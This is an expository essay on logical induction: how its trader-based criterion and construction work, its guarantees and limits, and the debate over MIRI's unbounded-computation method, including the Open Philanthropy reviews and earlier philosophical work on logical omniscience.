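*Logical Induction* gives the example of a program, prg, that takes a number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2. No general proof of this exists, but each case has one, because a record of the run is a proof. Even if the runs are so long that the deductive process settles prg(n) only on day 10ⁿ, the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down.

In a logical inductor, the price of this sentence on day n must approach $1:

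1. Suppose that the price is below 80 cents on infinitely many days.
2. A trader with $1 waits for such a day and buys a share of that day's sentence.
3. The trader waits for the run to finish and collects $1, a profit of more than 20 cents.
4. It then repeats this forever, never risking more than it started with, and its profit has no limit.
5. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the price is below 80 cents on only finitely many days. The same argument works for 99 cents, or any other price below $1.

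The inductor therefore comes to believe the sentence about prg(n) by day n, although deduction won't confirm it until day 10ⁿ. The result holds for every sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however fast their proofs grow. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

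The argument also shows how long learning might take. If the trader buys a share on day 1, it collects on day 10. A share bought on day 10 pays out on day 10¹⁰, and one bought that day pays out on day 10^(10^10). By then the trader has made three trades and earned little more than 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that they designed their traders to make the proofs easy, and that cleverer traders would profit sooner. But the criterion sets no deadline for traders to correct the prices.

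Even if the inductor can't predict whether prg(n) will be 0, 1 or 2, its prices for the three claims must approach a total of $1. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly profit by buying one share of each when the total is too low, or selling one of each when it is too high. If 0 comes up half the time, 1 and 2 come up a quarter of the time each, and no efficient method finds any further pattern, the prices approach 50, 25 and 25 cents. The prices also come to reflect partial patterns. If prg(n) is 0 whenever a helper program reports an error, the price of "prg(n) is 0" will end up no lower than the price of "the helper reports an error", except for a gap that shrinks to zero.

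The same applies to distant digits of pi. If a series of positions grows too fast for anyone to compute the digits in time, the price of "the digit is 7" approaches 10 cents, provided that no efficient method can predict these digits, even one that can consult the inductor's own prices. Nobody has proved this assumption about pi.

A logical inductor solves both problems that MIRI had separated. Every logical inductor is inductively coherent, and the theorem about frequencies also covers the awkward sequence of coins, because it uses EvOp's idea of judging predictions only after earlier answers have come in. But the definition of a logical inductor doesn't limit the algorithm's running time, as the Benford test did.

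### Finding prices that no trader can beat

A definition doesn't guarantee that anything satisfies it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one, which sets its prices on day n as follows:

1. **List the traders.** Pair every program with every polynomial, and run each program for only as many steps as its polynomial allows. If it hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. The list contains every polynomial-time trader.
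2. **Give them budgets.** For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy that can lose at most b dollars. The algorithm scales down the copy's orders whenever they might cost more than this in some plausible world.
3. **Pool them in one firm.** The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b), and only the first n traders take part on day n. All the copies together can lose at most $2, since that is the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over every k and b. If any trader could make unlimited profit, the firm could too.
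4. **Find prices at which the firm gains nothing.** Consider a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, but never goes above 1 or below 0. Because the strategies are continuous, so is this rule. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under it. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world.
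5. **Round the prices.** The exact solution may involve irrational numbers. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars that day.

Over all days the firm gains less than $1. It therefore doesn't exploit the market, and by step 3 neither does any trader.

The inductor has to do more computation than the traders to keep them from exploiting its prices. On day n, it runs the first n traders and combines their strategies before choosing prices. It can still predict the results of computations far larger than its own.

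The extra work is enormous. In step 2, the algorithm must find the worst plausible world for each trader. If the relevant sentences are built from 400 basic sentences, there are about 10¹²⁰ ways to label those basic sentences true or false, roughly the number of variations in Shannon's chess tree. Step 5 is a blind search through every possible list of fractional prices.

### Convergence and calibration

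The price of each sentence converges over time. If it kept moving between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices form a coherent assignment of probabilities. The inductor therefore approaches knowledge of all of PA's consequences, but doesn't reach it on any particular day.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its final price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price instead fell to 0, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when it dropped below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it dropped below 1/4, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total and collect any number of shares, all of which pay out in some plausible world. A stronger version of the theorem addresses the flaw that ruled out Solomonoff induction as a prior for PA. Even an inductor that starts without PA's axioms ends up giving all of them together a probability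 above 0, so conditioning on them doesn't require dividing by zero.

Logical inductors are also calibrated, in a limited sense. Suppose a program can quickly write down each day's sentence, and PA proves or refutes each one. If the fraction of true sentences among those priced close to 80 cents settles on a value, that value is close to 80%. But the fraction may never settle. For example, the first sentence might depend on whether one very distant digit of pi is even, the next ten on another digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. The right price for each is 50 cents, but after a billion sentences in a row turn out to be true, even a perfect reasoner's record looks badly calibrated. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the record returns arbitrarily close to good calibration infinitely often.

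Calibration alone is easy to fake. If too many of the sentences a reasoner prices at 80% are false, it could also assign 80% to some that it knows to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove that no efficient method can pick out a group of sentences that the inductor consistently prices too high or too low, if the fraction of true sentences in the group converges. The guarantee extends to less regular groups if the inductor can learn whether each sentence is true before it prices the next.

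These theorems also apply to programs that never stop. Assuming that PA is consistent, the inductor's probability that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But its probability that the search will run forever, which is equivalent to PA being consistent, stays below 1 forever, because PA doesn't prove its own consistency.

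### Beliefs about its own prices

A logical inductor is a computable sequence, so sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices. One might claim, for example, that the price of a certain sentence on day n is between 60 and 70 cents. The inductor learns to assign this claim a probability near 1 if it is true and near 0 if it is false, except when the price is very close to 60 or 70 cents.

Sentences about their own price are harder to value. Let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price is below 80 cents, a share pays $1 and buyers profit. If it is 80 cents or higher, the share pays nothing and sellers profit. χₙ is built the same way as the program D, which printed the opposite of whatever a predictor expected. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents would profit at any price.

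This is why the traders' strategies must be continuous. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do nothing at some price in between. The price of χₙ on day n therefore approaches 80 cents, so closely that no trader can profit from guessing which side it is on. A reflective oracle handles a similar paradox by answering at random. A logical inductor is deterministic, but it has much the same effect because the digits that determine which side of 80 cents the price is on are too fine for the traders to use.

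The inductor also learns to trust its future prices. Its price for a sentence today approaches the price it expects to set on a later day, so it doesn't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. On the assumption that its later price for a sentence will be above 95%, it gives the sentence a probability of at least about 95% today, even if its current price is low. The Löbian obstacle rules out such strong self-trust for formal proof systems. The inductor avoids the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs and by allowing an error that shrinks over time. But this trust applies to the inductor's own later prices, and a parent agent would need a further argument to trust a successor of a different design.

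### What has a limit and what has none

The model limits the following:

- The deductive process publishes a finite set of sentences each day.
- Each trader has polynomial time to write its strategy, must respond continuously to prices, and can exploit the market only if its losses are bounded.
- In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed, only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on any day.

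It sets no limit on these:

- The inductor may take any finite time to compute a day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm, since it depends heavily on the order in which one lists the traders and the fractions.
- A trader may make any finite profit.
- The prices may be badly wrong for any finite number of days.

A "day" is therefore a stage in a computation, not a length of time, so a logical inductor that outpaces deduction may not save any computing time. The inductor has a good price for the sentence about prg(n) by day n, but computing that day's prices may take longer than the 10ⁿ steps needed to run prg(n).

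The theorem still has content. For any particular inductor, the time needed for day n is some computable function of n, and some programs have running times that grow faster than that function. For such a program, the inductor does reach a good estimate long before it could finish running the program.

In terms of the four meanings of unlimited computing power, each day's prices require a machine with no time limit, the final prices are the result of a limit procedure, and neither requires an oracle. Logical induction is an unbounded solution, like Shannon's exhaustive chess procedure. But its guesses are useful only to a reasoner that must answer before its computations have finished, whereas a chess player with Shannon's procedure and enough time doesn't need to guess.

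### No guarantee for any particular day

The logical induction criterion gives only asymptotic guarantees. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone sets every price to zero on day 23, or on any finite set of days. Even if the first 10⁵⁰ days were changed this way, every theorem about convergence, calibration and self-trust would still hold. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the prices on any day that a real machine could reach.

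A particular algorithm might do better than the criterion requires, but only up to a point. Suppose that a computable function f gave, for every provable sentence φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ always stays above 1 − ε. One could then run two searches side by side to find out whether any given sentence has a proof:

1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. Compute the inductor's prices, and look for a whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price is 1 − 1/b or less.

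If the sentence has a proof, search 1 finds it, and f guarantees that search 2 fails. If the sentence has no proof, its price settles below $1, so search 2 succeeds. One of the searches always ends, so together they would decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable. No program can do that for a theory like PA, so no such f exists. This applies to every logical inductor over such a theory.

The result rules out a single computable deadline for all provable sentences, but narrower kinds of question could still have useful deadlines. Garrabrant and colleagues expected a trade-off between how long an inductor takes each day and how many days it needs, and suggested measuring it in future work. Allowing the traders less time, for example a number of steps proportional to n², would make the inductor faster but cause it to miss more patterns.

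Garrabrant and colleagues compared their result with seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner. They had designed the algorithm to have two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and ten more followed. No algorithm of this kind can meet the requirement that a reasoner become certain of a general claim as it sees more and more of the claim's instances hold, because this conflicts with being both computable and coherent in the limit. The algorithm also fails two practical requirements, efficiency and the ability to concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. An agent choosing between quicksort and mergesort would have to wait while the algorithm assigned probabilities to sentences about everything else. They called it "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account of how to manage logical uncertainty".

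## Whether the answer concedes the method's limits

MIRI's researchers never meant anyone to run their algorithms, and they called logical induction impractical. Some critics objected less to the algorithms' slowness than to a theory of limited reasoning that begins by removing the limits. On their view, MIRI conceded the point when it answered the puzzle by putting the agent in a world too large for it to compute.

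MIRI could be conceding either of two things. The weak concession is that an unbounded solution covers only part of a problem and leaves limits on computing for later. The strong concession is that unbounded analysis can't explain what good reasoning with limited time and memory is. MIRI made the weak concession from the start. In MIRI's 2015 essay, Soares wrote that a brute-force solution "doesn't get you very far in the real world". The strong concession would be much more damaging, because reasoners with limited time and memory most need a theory of logical uncertainty.

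### The reviews of 2016

The most detailed criticism comes from the reviews that Open Philanthropy commissioned before its first large grant to MIRI. MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. The twelve reviewers were four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven professors of computer science and a graduate student.

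Open Philanthropy published nine of the reviews anonymously, five by outsiders and four by advisers. They cover three papers: the two on logical uncertainty that preceded logical induction, and one by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that checks proofs about software like itself. Logical induction was the fifth result. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so it went to no outside reviewer. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, saw it presented and reviewed it. Most of the reviewers therefore judged the two earlier papers on logical uncertainty without seeing the theory they led towards.

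Reviewers generally found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, though they rated the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar more highly. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms mostly reasonable, but replied that the two papers on logical uncertainty had led directly to a more significant result.

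Soares wrote down his predictions beforehand, giving an 8% chance that an outside reviewer would rate the paper on delayed answers "good" and a 20% chance for *Inductive Coherence*. He also expected complaints that the first of these papers ignored the usual simplifications of its field, and a reviewer did make that complaint. His forecasts show that he knew how the papers would look to outsiders, but they are not evidence that the outsiders were wrong.

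### The charge of self-defeat

One outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection objected that the paper on delayed answers relied on an infinite list of forecasters and unlimited computing power. The reviewer called it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to use these on a question that arises from a lack of computing power. The reviewer also considered replacing the infinite list with a finite one. The theorem still holds, but somebody has to choose the forecasters. If the computations are very complex, even the best forecaster on the list may be poor, and a learner that matches it will be equally poor.

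Soares answered other parts of this review but not that remark. His closest reply was to a different reviewer, who had complained that algorithms that search all possible proofs take exponential time. Soares wrote that MIRI was starting from ideals such as Solomonoff induction and "working inwards", not looking for practical algorithms. Those ideals are uncomputable, and they still don't explain how to reason about mathematical conjectures or the outputs of programs. He argued that a doubly exponential-time algorithm is at least computable, "which is progress".

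Soares's reply is progress, but it doesn't address reasoners with limited time. A machine with no time limit can run MIRI's algorithms, but it can also settle any question about a computation that finishes. It would be uncertain about such computations only if it had a deadline.

Still, the approach does not contradict itself, as "self-defeating" might suggest. The paper represents the shortage of computing power as a delay, so the learner has to predict answers before they arrive. One can study good prediction under delay without counting the computation the predictions require, much as an economist can study investment under uncertainty without counting the hours an investor spends thinking.

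The model omits the fact that a real reasoner makes its guesses on the same computer it could use to find the answers. If an ordinary calculation would take 10⁴⁰ steps, it would be absurd to use 10⁴⁵ on a careful guess, even if the reasoner has 10⁵⁰ available. A theory in which guesses take no computation can't be used to decide when to guess and when to calculate, which supports the weak concession.

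Another exchange with the same reviewer shows that analysis assuming unlimited computing power can still be useful to people with limited computing power. The reviewer asked why the paper hadn't used the exponentially weighted average, a standard method that needs little computation and reduces a forecaster's weight exponentially as its losses grow. Soares replied that it fails on the paper's example of a series of coins, each of which decides a longer run of predictions than the last. By the end of each run, the method is almost certain of whichever side that coin landed on. Making old losses count for less doesn't help. A faster computer wouldn't correct this fault, and one can find it without specifying the computer's speed.

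### What a system does before the limit

The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* for Open Philanthropy wanted to know "if a fixed system is behaving reasonably or not", but the paper's conditions concern only what an algorithm does eventually. An algorithm can meet them while being certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computation. The adviser thought a system that met all the conditions could still be dangerous with finite computing power, and that a well-calibrated system could be perfectly safe even if it missed some class of patterns.

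The adviser gave Q-learning as an example of more promising research. Q-learning is a popular way to train a system by reward, and it overestimates how good situations are. Suppose a situation offers ten moves, all worth exactly 0, and the system's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The system values the situation at its highest estimate, which is 1 unless all ten estimates are too low. That happens once in 1,024 cases, so the average value is about 0.998 instead of 0. Double Q-learning keeps two separate sets of estimates, using one to pick the best-looking move and the other to value it. The second set's estimate for that move isn't biased upward, so the average in this example is 0.

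Here the researchers found a systematic error in a system in use, explained it and corrected it. The adviser thought that studying real systems would also easily yield results like MIRI's. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, estimates its chance of winning from each position. If it has a winning strategy from one position, it should also rate as winning any position from which it can move to that one. This is a logical relation between estimates, much like the ones in *Inductive Coherence*, and AlphaGo's estimates would satisfy it perfectly with an infinitely large search. The adviser expected stronger results than MIRI's about how the estimates improve as the search grows.

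An outside reviewer of the same paper raised a related difficulty. Let M(n, φ) be the algorithm's probability for a sentence φ at stage n. Somebody who has to decide soon can only use a small n, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no general method could tell how close such an early value is to the final one. The suspicion is correct for any algorithm whose probabilities approach a coherent assignment that is certain of PA:

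1. Suppose that a program could always tell whether M(n, φ) is within a given margin of its final value. One could then calculate the final probability of any sentence as precisely as one liked, by running the algorithm until the program approved a value.
2. Go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting each sentence or its negation. The sentences accepted so far have some probability above 0 of all being true. Adding either the next sentence or its negation must keep that probability above 0, so calculate both options ever more precisely until one is certainly above 0, and accept that one.
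3. The accepted sentences never contradict PA, because a contradiction would have probability 0. The result is a program that gives a consistent yes or no to every question in arithmetic.
4. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 strengthening of Gödel's theorem rules out such a program, so the program in step 1 can't exist either.

Anyone who judges early guesses by their distance from a coherent limit generally can't measure that distance, so the problem isn't specific to MIRI's algorithm. A theory of reasoning with limited computing power needs another standard, such as how often claims assigned 80% probability turn out to be true.

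Soares agreed that work on fixed systems was a good place to focus effort, but thought the machine learning community would do it anyway, so MIRI could add more elsewhere. He described MIRI's research as using simple mathematical models to fill "the most basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning". He thought the real disagreement was about strategy, namely whether dedicated research could change how people build AI, and how hard it would be to make AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. This is a reasonable answer to what MIRI should do, but it doesn't show that an asymptotic guarantee is informative about a system that has to act now.

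The strong concession is therefore justified for asymptotic results. It applies to logical induction too, because its criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any day that a real machine could reach.

The concession doesn't extend to every use of an imaginary computer. Researchers can also suppose that they have unlimited computing power themselves and ask which program does best among those that finish within 10⁵⁰ steps, which is a question about reasoning with limited computing power. But they would still have to decide which questions the programs should answer and how to score them, and they couldn't settle those choices by computing more.

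The adviser who reviewed the paper on delayed answers explained why a theory of reasoning with limited computing power would be worth having. A learner can go wrong because none of its hypotheses is true, but it can largely avoid this by considering a huge range of them, such as every program up to a certain length. Its remaining errors come from having too little data to choose between the hypotheses, or too little computing power to work out what they predict. Statisticians understand the shortage of data fairly well. A good theory of computational error would help a system report its uncertainty accurately. But the adviser thought the paper largely assumed the answer, because it supposed that some forecaster on the list does as well on long computations as on short ones.

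### Where researchers look

In the comments on MIRI's 2015 essay, jacob_cannell suggested that assuming a vast computer could make it harder to find the right algorithm. His example was simulating an infinite universe. He argued that thinking about enormous computing power is a distraction there, because the solution is an algorithm whose computing needs depend on what it has to output, not on the size of the world. Some video games already work this way. Soares replied that one can always leave extra computing power unused, so at worst the assumption makes the problem no easier.

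Another reader, Kaj_Sotala, accepted this but argued that the assumption "might direct your attention towards wrong parts of the search space". The example was the diamond-maker, which has to keep counting carbon atoms after its model of the world changes to protons, neutrons and electrons. Kaj_Sotala suspected that this problem came from picturing an agent like AIXI, which has enough computing power to derive everything from one true model. A real system doesn't, so it would keep several models, some detailed and some rough, and switch between them as needed. It would still need to connect "carbon atom" in the rough model to the right arrangement of particles in the detailed one, and to keep its goal attached to that concept.

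Kaj_Sotala expected AI researchers to solve this version of the problem in the normal course of their work, since any generally intelligent system would need a solution. If that is right, the problem would fail one of MIRI's own filters, which excludes problems that ordinary research is likely to solve.

Soares didn't reply to Kaj_Sotala in the thread on MIRI's essay, but he answered another of jacob_cannell's claims, that once exact solutions are out of reach, the most interesting approximations are often too complex to analyse formally. Soares compared this to the expert systems of the 1970s, which used many improvised rules to reason from hand-written databases of logical statements. Their builders could have said that the world was too uncertain and too full of special cases for anything better. But Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole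 class of these improvised solutions. Soares believed that AI still lacked other tools of that kind.

His opponent, jacob_cannell, disputed the history, saying that graphical models quickly replaced or supplemented expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. Hand-built systems continued to dominate robotics, computer vision and speech recognition for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

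Pearl's models are an awkward example for MIRI in another way, because much of their value lies in saving memory and computation. A table giving the probability of every combination of thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient needs 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, or slightly more than a billion. In a graphical model, arrows connect the facts that directly affect one another, and if no fact has more than three arrows pointing to it, 240 numbers are enough. The full table is the unbounded solution, and it was known from probability theory long before Pearl. His advance was to find a structure small enough for people to store and use. The case shows that theory can improve on improvised rules, as Soares said, but much of the theory here was about how to work with limited memory and computation.

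Logical induction has the kind of gap we would expect from Kaj_Sotala's argument. Its algorithm can't concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision, which a reasoner with no limits would never need to do. This one case doesn't prove that assuming unlimited computing power generally misleads researchers. The objection also doesn't establish the strong concession, because a method can draw attention away from a question and still be able to answer it.

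### When to let the budget grow

A third reader, eli_sennesh, thought MIRI was creating paradoxes for itself. In the thread on MIRI's essay, he argued that if two agents each have an unspecified but unlimited number of steps, neither can reason properly about the other, and researchers end up with "a bunch of paradox theorems". He preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who started with finite quantities and let them grow only at the end.

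A puzzle about random numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose two people each pick a positive whole number, with every number equally likely. If the first person picks 10, infinitely many numbers are larger and only ten are not, so the second person's number seems certain to be larger. The same is true whatever the first person picks. But the same reasoning, starting with the second person's number, leads to the conclusion that the first person's is certain to be larger.

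The puzzle disappears if the numbers run only from 1 to 1,000. If the first person picks 10, there is a 99% chance that the second person's number is larger. If the first person picks 990, the chance is 1%. The average over all picks is 49.95%, and it approaches 50% as the range grows. The contradiction arises only if one makes the range infinite before taking the average.

Budgets in Matching Pennies behave similarly. If the player who wants the coins to match has 10⁵¹ steps and the opponent has 10⁵⁰, the first player can run the opponent's program and copy its choice. If the budgets are reversed, the opponent wins. If both have unlimited computing power, the outcome is undefined until somebody specifies how the two budgets grow, just as there is no answer to which of two infinite random numbers is larger.

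This is good advice about how to set up a model, and MIRI's defenders partly agreed with it; one of them had asked for unbounded algorithms to be limits of bounded ones. But starting with finite budgets doesn't remove every difficulty with self-reference. No predictor, even one limited to 10⁵⁰ steps, can correctly predict a program that runs it and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Soares told an adviser who expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs that such arguments aren't specific to systems based on logic. He added that if a rule of thumb approximates something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either.

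A computing budget does change the form of the difficulty. In Matching Pennies, a deadline stops the players from simulating each other endlessly, but at least one of them then predicts wrongly. Researchers can count these errors and try to reduce them. The objection therefore shows that some unbounded models leave out the quantity of interest, the ratio between the budgets. This is only the weak concession, because a researcher can put that ratio back into the model.

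### Requirements added by hand

MIRI's own practice suggests a further objection. When an unbounded solution looks too easy, MIRI's researchers are supposed to identify what it left out and require the next solution to include it. This is how they came to require that a parent approve its successor without knowing everything the successor would do. The parent still has unlimited computing power, but it isn't allowed to run the exact simulation that would have solved the problem.

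Adding the right rules can keep any problem open even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a chess program must choose its moves without ever following a line of play to the end of the game. Shannon's exhaustive procedure breaks this rule, so perfect chess becomes an open problem again, however powerful the computer. Nobody would add chess to MIRI's list on that basis, because the only reason for the rule is that real computers are too slow to search the whole tree.

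A requirement therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on limited computing power. The requirement about successors has such a reason, because without it each generation would have to be weaker than the last, however powerful the first was.

Logical uncertainty adds the requirement that answers arrive late. In logical induction, the deductive process outputs theorems slowly, however much the inductor computes in a day. One could justify the delay by saying that real reasoners are short of time, but then unlimited computing would remove the problem, as the critics say. MIRI instead justifies it by saying that an agent's world contains computations as long as its own. That is a good reason if the agent has rivals or successors of similar power, but not if it is far more powerful than everything around it.

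In his replies to the reviewers, Soares gave reasons of both kinds. He mentioned the difficulty of reasoning about long computations that include the reasoner itself. But he also pointed to limited computing power, writing that he expected any artificial general intelligence to face "heavy deductive limitations". And he described the whole problem of AI as one of logical uncertainty. Let f be the function that takes an agent's next action and returns how good the universe will be if the agent takes it. The agent has to find an action that makes f large. If f is known and can always be calculated, and there are finitely many actions, a machine with no time limit could solve this by brute force, as it could chess.

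So the test of unlimited computing power didn't select logical uncertainty by itself. The selection also depended heavily on the requirement of late answers, and some of MIRI's reasons for that requirement were about limited resources. The critics are right about claim 1, at least as a description of how the method selects problems. But the requirement may still be a good one, and the objection doesn't settle what a theory that meets the requirement can explain.

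### Dewey's estimate

Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours in 2016 trying to understand MIRI's agenda, according to Open Philanthropy. In 2017, when he was leading Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, he published his own assessment of the part that includes logical uncertainty. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and Solomonoff induction were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason. He also agreed that nobody should feel safe with an advanced AI unless some description of what it is doing gives them confidence in it. He doubted whether MIRI's kind of theory would provide that description.

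Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that this research would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if it reached maturity while people did little other work on alignment. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches, mainly training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He looked for cases in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and found none. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he considered this much weaker support than MIRI's case needed.

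One of his worries was that a practical approximation might lose most of the properties that made the ideal attractive, though he hadn't gathered evidence on this. Shannon's practical chess program kept the structure of the ideal, since it still assumes that each side chooses its best continuation. There is less reason for confidence with logical induction, because its attractive properties are facts about an infinite sequence of prices, and a program that stops after a thousand days doesn't automatically have any of them.

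Soares replied that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with logical as well as empirical uncertainty, and that MIRI wasn't trying to prevent one particular failure. He expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the way probability theory is useful in machine learning. Despite his low estimate, Dewey didn't oppose the work. He thought a 10% chance was enough to justify supporting some of it, since few other people were likely to fund or do it.

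That year, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. One major reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding. The review resolved some of the doubts about technical quality that the earlier papers had raised. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

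### After a decade of neural networks

The advisers agreed most strongly about deep learning. In 2016, Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus among them that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Ten of those years have now passed, and the leading AI systems are trained neural networks.

Soares had considered this possibility in the thread on MIRI's essay. He imagined asking a programmer from the future how to make a machine build models of the world at several levels, and he expected the programmer to explain an algorithm. He wondered whether jacob_cannell instead expected the answer "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time", which is much closer to how companies build AI in 2026.

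In the same discussion, eli_sennesh also expected something else, writing that, as far as he knew, nobody sincerely believed that superintelligence built from deep neural networks would arrive soon. A reader replied in 2025, on a copy of MIRI's essay that includes the old comments, that this was "deeply ironic" to read less than ten years later.

The success of neural networks counts more against MIRI's hopes than against its argument. In 2016 Soares agreed with the advisers that people were unlikely, by default, to have a strong principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. But he thought aligning such systems without that understanding would be harder than the advisers expected, and that basic research had a better chance than they thought of changing which kind of system came first. Basic research of MIRI's kind hasn't changed that so far. People still dispute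 how hard it is to align systems that nobody fully understands.

Critics of agent foundations still complain that it has not connected its idealised models to real systems. Its defenders have cited a 2025 result by Peter Bloem as a possible beginning. He found that training a network first on a task resembling Solomonoff induction improves its later predictions of text. This is some evidence that Solomonoff induction describes part of what trained networks do. But it is an ideal of learning from data, and it assumes the learner can work out what each hypothesis predicts. A network could approximate that ideal well and still be bad at judging claims it has no time to check.

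Neural networks haven't made the conceptual question obsolete, because they are bounded reasoners themselves. A network asked to predict whether a long program will print "yes" must answer after a limited amount of computing, usually without running the program. Training can make such guesses accurate when the trainers have many similar questions with known answers. The goal is less clear when a question is unlike the others and its answer may not be known for years. Ryan Williams's 70% estimate for the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an example. Theorems about what a reasoner believes in the limit don't determine whether that estimate was a good one for someone with the knowledge and computing power of 2018.

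## Theories that start from a limited reasoner

Researchers were asking what to believe before a computation has finished long before MIRI put logical uncertainty on its list. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, wrote about the question for decades. Several philosophers also wrote about it, including Gaifman, whose earlier work had described an omniscient reasoner. They all began with people and machines that run out of time, so they didn't need to imagine an enormous computer. Their work bears on claim 3, that its method led MIRI to the problem.

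### Probabilities that change by thinking

A chess program's estimate of White's chance of winning changes while it searches, even though the position stays the same. Suppose it looks two moves ahead and gives White a 60% chance. It then looks two moves further, finds a sacrifice that forces mate, and raises the figure to 100%. A coherent reasoner would have assigned 100% from the start. I. J. Good called a probability that can change in this way an evolving probability, and later a dynamic probability. He applied the idea to computer chess in a 1977 paper.

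Good also asked when a reasoner should stop thinking. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), quote his definition of what he called type II rationality: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Suppose a player can make move A, which gives a 60% chance of winning. Move B seems to give 55%, but a minute's analysis will show whether its chance is really 75% or 35%, which are equally likely. A player who does the analysis will choose B at 75% half the time and A at 60% the other half, for an average of 67.5%. The analysis is worth doing if having a minute less on the clock lowers the player's chance of winning by less than 7.5 percentage points.

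Estimating the value of a minute's analysis also takes time, as does deciding whether to estimate it. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess player with a time limit for each move. The ideal player by Good's definition runs the search that produces the best move possible within that limit, but finding that search may take far more computation than running it. They write that the procedure Good actually proposed for chess was simple and nearly practical but far from optimal.

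Dynamic probabilities can't be expected to obey the laws of probability at every moment. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, explains that obeying those laws itself takes computation. Good's reasoner can only try to become more coherent as it reasons.

### Worlds that nobody has ruled out

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) begins with a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The standard theory requires her to compute the digit, even if doing so costs more than the prize. The example came from the statistician L. J. Savage, one of the theory's founders.

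Hacking's remedy was to consider the worlds that the person hasn't ruled out, instead of every logically possible world as in the Dutch book argument. Before she computes the digit, she has ten such worlds, one for each value, although nine of them contain a contradiction. She can bet on 7 at 10%, and no bookmaker can show her that she loses in all ten. Once she computes the digit, she must rule out nine of them.

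This permits her uncertainty but constrains her probabilities very little. She would be just as safe from a sure loss if she gave 7 a probability of 90% and divided the remaining 10% among the other digits.

In 2004 Gaifman developed a related idea in a paper on reasoning with limited resources. His reasoner considers a finite collection of sentences and has to respect only the logical relations it can prove using sentences in that collection. For example, it may remain uncertain whether a large number is prime until the multiplication that would settle the matter is added to the collection. The theory takes the collection as given, so it doesn't explain which sentences are worth adding, which is another form of Good's question about when to think further.

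The plausible worlds of logical induction are much the same device.

### What Einstein learned about Mercury

The philosopher Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), came to the problem from the history of science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century. Clark Glymour, another philosopher, had pointed out that Bayesians can't make sense of this argument. If a scientist already knows the evidence e, its probability is 1, and so is its probability given a new hypothesis h. Bayes' rule then changes nothing:

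P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e) = P(h) × 1 / 1 = P(h)

Garber replied that Einstein learned in 1915 that his theory entails Mercury's orbit. The old evidence would have been useless only to a logically omniscient Einstein, who would have known this as soon as he wrote down the equations.

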